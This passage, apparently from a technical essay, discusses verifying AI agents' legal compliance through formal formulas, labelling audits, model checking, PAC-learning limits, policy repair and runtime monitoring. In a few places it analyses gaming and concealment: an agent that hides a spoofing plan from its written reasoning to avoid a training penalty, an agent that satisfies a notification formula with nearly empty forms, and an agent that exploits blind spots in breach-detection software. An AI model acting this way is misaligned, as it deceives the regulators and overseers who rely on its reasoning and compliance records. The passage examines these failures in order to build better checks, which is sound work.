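Formal tests of intent could help prove what a company knew under existing law. If a company deployed an agent after its own test showed that the agent bids only to move the price, it could hardly deny knowing this. That gives companies a reason not to test, although courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A company that wants its agent to comply can make passing the tests a design requirement without settling whether the agent has a mind.

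### What stated reasoning is worth

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act, which looks like direct evidence of purpose. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", added that the user would say it only after saying "monkey", and asked the model to write down its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it first had to get the user to say "monkey", and it turned to "banana" once the user had done so. The stated plan matched the change in behaviour, so each supported the other. But the researchers had supplied the goal and asked for the reasoning, so the test provides little evidence about purposes that a model has reason to hide.

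Such evidence can be ambiguous. In another of their tests, GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive. When the user named the explosive and added that they already knew how to make it, the model refused. Under the behavioural test, the model had intended to teach the user, because it changed its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the content until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have recognised the content from the start and given more weight to being harmless once the user mentioned it. A sentence meant to guarantee an outcome can also change what a language model believes or tries to do.

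If a trading agent writes "place the bid to show demand, cancel before it fills", that is strong evidence of spoofing, as it would be if a human trader wrote it. A statement that it wants to buy is weaker evidence of innocence, because a spoofing agent could easily write the same thing. In one English murder trial, the judge told the jury to infer intent from "what he did, what he said and all the circumstances of the case". For a trading agent, the circumstances can include the results of tests that no court could run on a person, such as repeating the same decision many times in a market where the price is certain to rise.

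Using an agent's stated reasoning as a constraint would make it weaker evidence of intent. If training penalises an agent for writing that it plans to cancel an order, the agent can avoid the penalty either by not spoofing or by not writing down the plan. The penalty alone does not favour giving up spoofing, which remains profitable.

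## How can anyone check that the agent complies?

Suppose the company tells its regulator that the incident agent has never missed a notification deadline. For this to be true, the formula has to match the law, the labels have to match the facts, and the policy has to satisfy the formula. All three conditions must still hold once the agent is in use. Each of these requirements needs its own kind of check, because passing one check doesn't show that the other requirements are met.

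### Does the formula match the law?

People have to compare the formula with the statute, because a program would need both to have precise meanings and only the formula does. They find the comparison easier with cases than with symbols. Governatori described to lawyers what a company had done under the invented privacy act and asked whether it was lawful, without asking them to read temporal logic. A designer can do the same for Article 33 by writing a few dozen short histories, asking lawyers to mark each one lawful or unlawful, and running the formula on all of them to see whether the results match.

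Two specialists who encode the same article separately may produce different formulas. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues found that some clauses of their yacht contract could be encoded in several ways, with different legal meanings. Article 33 leaves at least four points open: whether an unread alert makes the company aware, whether hour 72 itself is in time, whether a nearly empty form counts as a notification, and who may decide that the risk is low. If each point has two readings, there are 16 possible formulas. If two specialists have an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing on each point, they have a 41 percent chance of producing the same formula.

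A program can find the cases on which the two encoders' formulas disagree. It builds one automaton that accepts traces where the first formula is true and the second is false, and another for the reverse. If either automaton accepts a trace, such as one with a notification sent exactly in hour 72, lawyers decide whether that trace complies. If neither accepts any trace, the formulas are equivalent, though both encoders may have made the same mistake.

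People disagree about whether the agent complied in some histories. Lawyers call a term like "undue delay" open-textured, meaning that its application is clear in many cases and unsettled in others. A program that uses a fixed limit gives a definite verdict even in the unsettled cases. The designer can instead add a third verdict, "disputed", and send those cases to a person. The program then decides fewer cases, but it does not hide the disagreement.

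An agent can also satisfy a formula that every lawyer approved and still defeat its purpose. If "notified" becomes true whenever the company submits the form, the agent could submit a nearly empty form within an hour of every alert. It would never be late, but the authority would receive thousands of useless reports. The lawyers' histories would probably not include this behavior, because they describe how ordinary companies behave. To look for such loopholes, a designer can train a second agent in simulation that must satisfy the formula but is rewarded for telling the authority as little as possible. Each loophole it finds becomes a new test history. Even if the search finds none, some may still exist.

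The histories remain useful when the law changes. If the deadline moves from 72 to 96 hours and nothing else changes, only the verdicts on notifications in hours 73 to 96 should change. Any other difference points to a mistake in the new formula. The company's logs also need enough detail for the new rule. If they record only whether a risk was low, nobody can later tell which of the other breaches carried the high risk that the proposed text requires.

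### Do the labels match the facts?

Suppose employees and customers report 1,000 data breaches to the company, and it must notify the authority of each one. The labelling function fails to recognise 20 of the reports, and the agent notifies the authority of the other 980 on time. In the log, a timely "notified" follows every "aware", so the formula is true of every trace and the recorded compliance rate is 100 percent, although the actual rate is 98 percent.

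An auditor who checks only the 980 recorded incidents will never find the 20 missed reports, because they are among the messages that the software did not label as breaches. If there are 99,020 such messages, a random sample of 1,000 has an 82 percent chance of containing none of the 20. Planting known breaches is more efficient. If the company plants 149 breaches and the software recognises them all, the company can be 95 percent confident that the software misses fewer than 2 percent of similar breaches. Real breaches may be harder to recognise than planted ones.

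Trained people also disagree about labels. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) studies an agent that schedules bridge repairs using the US inspection scale, which runs from 0 to 9. A bridge rated 5 or 6 is in fair condition, and one rated 4 or below is in poor condition. Gross notes that inspectors' ratings of the same component can differ by several points, enough to change a bridge's rating from fair to poor. He nevertheless treats every rating as correct, because modeling inspection errors would require data that rarely exist.

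Training can make labelling errors more common. An agent penalised only for breaches the software detects has an incentive to seek out situations in which the software misses them. The company should therefore measure the error rate on runs of the trained agent as well as on records from before training.

### Calculating the probability of a breach

If the formula and the labels are right, the remaining question about the policy is mathematical. Probabilistic model checking answers it by calculation instead of test runs. Once the designer fixes the policy, the extended MDP has no choices left and becomes a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with known probabilities. Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching "violated" from state s. Then

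x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) x(s′),

where the sum covers all possible next states s′. The value of x is 1 in the violated state and 0 wherever a violation has become impossible. A program solves these equations for every state together. The earlier table of the agent's chances of finishing a notification in time came from a small calculation of this kind.

Gross trained an agent to maintain three bridges from a shared budget and calculated a 3.5 percent probability that it would violate the safety requirement within 20 years. The lowest achievable probability was zero, so the risk came from the agent's policy rather than the task. Gross cautions that the transition probabilities were artificial. The figure is therefore precise for the model but does not forecast the risk for real bridges.

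The policy in such a calculation can be a neural network. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, build the Markov chain by starting in the first state, running the network to see how it would act there, and repeating this for every state the policy can reach. The size of the network does not matter, because the program uses only its outputs.

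Their results also show why the program has to check the policy exactly as the agent will use it. One agent played a climbing game with falling objects and chose its actions partly at random. The probability of a collision was 0 when the program checked only the most likely action in each state, but 1 when it included every action the agent might take. Presumably a small risk at each step becomes a near certainty in a game with no time limit.

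The method requires a list of states, and the list grows quickly. Gross and Spieker needed 22 minutes for an environment with 15,625 states. Suppose the incident agent's environment has 10,000 states and the agent can have three 72-hour duties at once. The extended MDP then has up to 3.9 billion states, which would take about ten years at the same speed. Designers also tend to use neural networks where nobody can list the states, for instance because the agent receives images or continuous measurements.

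Another approach is to analyse the network itself. A program takes a region of inputs, such as all sensor readings close to a given one, and tries to prove that the network never chooses a forbidden action there. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains that even checking a single decision this way is NP-hard, so the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. On one aircraft collision-avoidance task, finding every input that led to an unsafe action took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method found 91 percent of the unsafe region in 13 seconds.

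A deadline involves many decisions in a row, so the program must combine the network with the environment and the automaton. Its approximations become less precise with every step. Marzari and colleagues report that researchers have no standard benchmarks for comparing such methods.

Policies that keep their own memory are even harder to check. The incident agent doesn't need a memory because it reads the automaton's state, but a recurrent network stores a summary of the past as a long list of numbers. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that current methods cannot effectively verify such policies. Language models pose a similar problem because their next action can depend on everything in the conversation so far.

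### What training can guarantee

Model checking also requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually does not have. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked which LTL formulas an agent can learn with a guarantee without them. Their standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which requires the algorithm to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities.

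They prove that such an algorithm exists if and only if the formula is decidable within a finite horizon, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it.

An adapted version of their example shows why. A website has two unmarked buttons, one that sends the notification and one that permanently deletes it. Each press works with a small probability p and otherwise does nothing. If the duty is to notify eventually, an agent that keeps pressing the right button is certain to succeed, and one that keeps pressing the wrong button is certain to fail. Until a press has worked, the agent can only guess. Yang and colleagues show that it needs at least

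log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.05, that is about 230 when p is 0.01 and about 23,000 when p is 0.0001. Since p can be as small as we like, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment.

A limit of 72 presses removes the problem. If p is 0.0001, even the right button works within 72 presses only 0.7 percent of the time, so guessing wrong lowers the chance of success by at most 0.7 percentage points. An algorithm that has to come within one percentage point of the best policy can ignore events this rare. This is why a duty to notify within 72 hours is learnable in this sense and a duty to notify eventually is not. The guarantee may still be of little use, because a policy that almost never notifies counts as near-optimal when no other policy does much better.

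Prohibitions without an end date fail the test too. "Never delete the logs" can become false at any future step. So can the complete Article 33 formula, which begins with "always" and covers every breach the company will ever discover. The guarantee applies to a single incident or to runs with a fixed maximum length, but not to runs that merely end at some point. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, point out that satisfying an LTLf formula amounts to reaching a target state. Without a time limit, that goal is not PAC-learnable if nothing is known about the transition probabilities.

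It becomes possible if the designer knows the smallest non-zero transition probability. Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm starts with a guess at this probability and, at each stage, halves the guess, the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure. They prove that, with probability 1, the algorithm produces only optimal policies from some stage onwards. In their benchmarks this happened quickly. But the stage depends on quantities the designer does not know, so the company cannot tell its regulator when the algorithm has reached it.

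Knowing the smallest probability may not help much in practice either. The guarantee in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) depends on how long a run takes to reveal its long-term behaviour, and the paper derives an upper limit on this time from the smallest probability. For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is about 740 billion steps. The true time may be far shorter, but the designer would have to know that in advance.

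One reason to train with penalties is that discounted rewards have PAC guarantees, but these guarantees cover the discounted number of breaches, not the probability of a breach. Other reward schemes match a temporal formula only as a parameter approaches a limit it can never reach. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes them as proxies for the true objective.

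### Checking the reward and repairing the policy

If a designer does have a model, a failed check should lead to a better policy. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combine model checking and repair in a deontic logic called expected act utilitarianism. In this logic, an agent ought to ensure an outcome if every policy with the highest expected reward guarantees it. The outcome is a temporal formula with a probability attached, such as "with probability at least 0.75, never fly over the playground". The check has three steps:

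1. Compute the policy with the highest expected reward.
2. Remove every action that this policy does not take.
3. Use the model checker Storm to test the formula on the Markov chain that remains.

Unlike a legal duty, an obligation in this logic disappears when breaking it yields more reward. The check is therefore most useful as a test of the reward function. If it fails, the designer has written a reward that favours breaking the rule. Even if it succeeds, the trained agent may still break the rule, because it may not have learned the best policy.

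Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. Each move succeeds 70 percent of the time and otherwise takes the drone in another direction. The highest-reward policy almost always takes the drone over a playground. To repair the policy, a program calculates how a small change in each action's probability would affect both the expected reward and the chance of avoiding the playground. It can adjust the probabilities using the average of the two effects, or it can alternate, improving the chance of avoiding the playground while that chance is below 0.75 and the reward while it is above.

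| Policy | Expected reward | Chance of avoiding the playground |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 142 | Close to 0 |
| Repaired by averaging | Just under 110 | Close to 1 |
| Repaired by alternating | Almost 120 | About 0.75 |

The alternating method gets more reward because it takes all the risk the threshold permits, so the drone still crosses the playground on about one flight in four. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say the threshold should come from a risk analysis. For a legal duty that applies on every flight, the threshold would have to be close to 0.998, the highest value achievable in the wind.

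They also tested agents that did not know the rewards in advance, in 24 random grid worlds where the agent's probability of avoiding coins had to be above 0.75. A shield blocked forbidden actions during training. The average probability of compliance rose but levelled off below the required value. When the agents learned only from reward while the shield was on, their probability of complying without it fell below 0.2. This supports the earlier concern that an agent trained with a shield may come to depend on it.

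In another test, the printed formula does not match the rule it was meant to encode. The rule was that the drone could fly over the playground if it first stopped at a checkpoint for a safety inspection. The formula requires a 0.9 chance of visiting the checkpoint if the chance of crossing the playground is at least 0.75. Read literally, it lets a drone that crosses the playground on 74 percent of its flights skip every inspection. It also does not require the inspection to come before the crossing, or even to take place on the same flight.

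A designer can also use the logic to check duties that follow a breach. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas forced the drone to slip towards the playground and then tested whether its best policy would take it back to the start. For Article 33, a designer could start the check at hour 73, with no notification sent, and test whether the agent still sends one and explains the delay.

The published checks of obligations took 21 to 25 seconds each on an old laptop processor, using a 50,000-state model of a pole-balancing task. That is much faster than Gross and Spieker's method, which has to query a neural network in every state. But the model was an approximation built from recordings of random play.

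*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) presents an algorithm designed to avoid breaking the rule during the repair. It starts with a policy that satisfies the formula and changes the action in one state at a time. Each time, it picks the highest-value action among those that keep the probability of success from that state above the required level. The paper gives a proof that every policy along the way satisfies the formula and that the last one is a local optimum, meaning that no single permitted change would improve it.

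As printed, the algorithm does not guarantee compliance. Suppose the company requires a 90 percent chance of timely notification. The evidence has a 95 percent chance of surviving the first hour, and if it does, careful drafting always succeeds. A quicker method of drafting succeeds 92 percent of the time and leaves more time for servers. The algorithm accepts the quicker method because 92 is above 90, but the chance from the start is then 0.95 × 0.92, or about 87 percent, which breaks the requirement. Rechecking the formula from the initial state after each change would prevent this.

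The experiments used one model with four states and one with six. The algorithm found the best policy in the smaller model but stopped at a worse policy in the larger one. Adding random changes helped the algorithm move past that worse policy, but on the harder of two formulas, even the best setting reached the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

### What a clean test record proves

When a model is too large to check, the company can run the agent many times and count breaches. If the probability of a breach is p per run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives a 95 percent upper bound on p of about 3/n. After 10,000 runs without a breach, the bound is 0.03 percent per run, or up to 300 breaches in a million runs. Neufeld and colleagues played 10,000 games with each Pac-Man agent, so even zero breaches would have given only this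 bound. To support a claim of at most one breach in a million runs, the company would need about three million runs without a breach.

The bound is much weaker for duties that rarely arise. If only one run in 100 contains a data breach, 10,000 runs test the duty to notify about 100 times. A perfect record then shows only that the agent misses fewer than about 3 percent of notification deadlines.

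Repeated testing can also mislead. An agent with a breach rate of 0.03 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing the 10,000-run test by luck. If a company tests 20 such agents, the chance that at least one will pass is 64 percent. A company that picks an agent because it passed should test it again on fresh runs.

### Monitoring the agent in use

After deployment, a monitor can run the rule's automaton on the live trace. If the company discovered a breach 40 hours ago and has not notified the authority, the monitor cannot yet report either compliance or a violation. The verdict stays open until the company sends the notification or the 72-hour deadline passes. Some rules never produce one of the two final verdicts, for the same reason that agents cannot learn them with a PAC guarantee.

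| Rule | Can the monitor confirm compliance? | Can it confirm a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Notify within 72 hours of this incident | Yes, when the company notifies | Yes, after hour 72 |
| Notify eventually | Yes, when the company notifies | No |
| Never delete the logs | No, as long as the agent runs | Yes |
| Avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75 | Not from one flight | Not from one flight |

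A company that counts open verdicts as compliance will look better than it should. If it has handled 97 incidents on time and three are still open, it should report 97 out of 97 with three undecided. It can also report how many hours remain for each, or the estimated risk of missing the deadline.

Even a correct proof can become outdated. Marzari and colleagues list differences between the model and reality, and environments that change over time, among the field's unsolved problems. The latest safe start, hour 63, was calculated by assuming that each hour of work on a notification succeeds with probability 0.9. If the logs record 160 successes in 200 hours, that assumption is almost certainly wrong, because at a true rate of 0.9 the chance of 160 or fewer successes is less than 1 in 10,000. Monitoring whether each hour of work succeeds reveals the problem earlier than waiting for missed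 deadlines.

Proofs and test results apply only to the policy that the company checked, so an agent that keeps learning after deployment needs new checks after each update.

### Why causation and intent are harder to audit

Two auditors with the same log and the same formula will agree on whether the agent met a deadline, but they need more than the log to check whether it followed rules about causation and intent.

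| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Did the company notify in time? | Correct labels with times |
| Did the late notification cause the customer's loss? | The same, plus a causal model and a default action |
| Did the trading agent bid in order to move the price? | The policy that placed the bid, and a market simulation the auditor can alter |

Two auditors can calculate correctly and still disagree about causation, because several causal models may fit the same data. Model checking is of limited help. Gross's tool can replace one action with another wherever the agent would have taken the first, then recalculate the probability of a violation. This shows how the agent's general use of an action affects the overall risk, but not whether a particular delay caused a particular loss.

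To check intent, the auditor has to rerun the decision under changed conditions, which requires the exact version of the policy that acted. A company that retrains its agent every week and keeps only the latest version loses the evidence needed to check decisions made by earlier versions.

A company can make later audits easier by adding a temporal duty to keep records. Before each risky action, the agent would have to store its policy version, its observations, the alternatives it considered and their estimated values. A monitor can check that the agent made each record before acting, but not that the recorded estimates determined the action.
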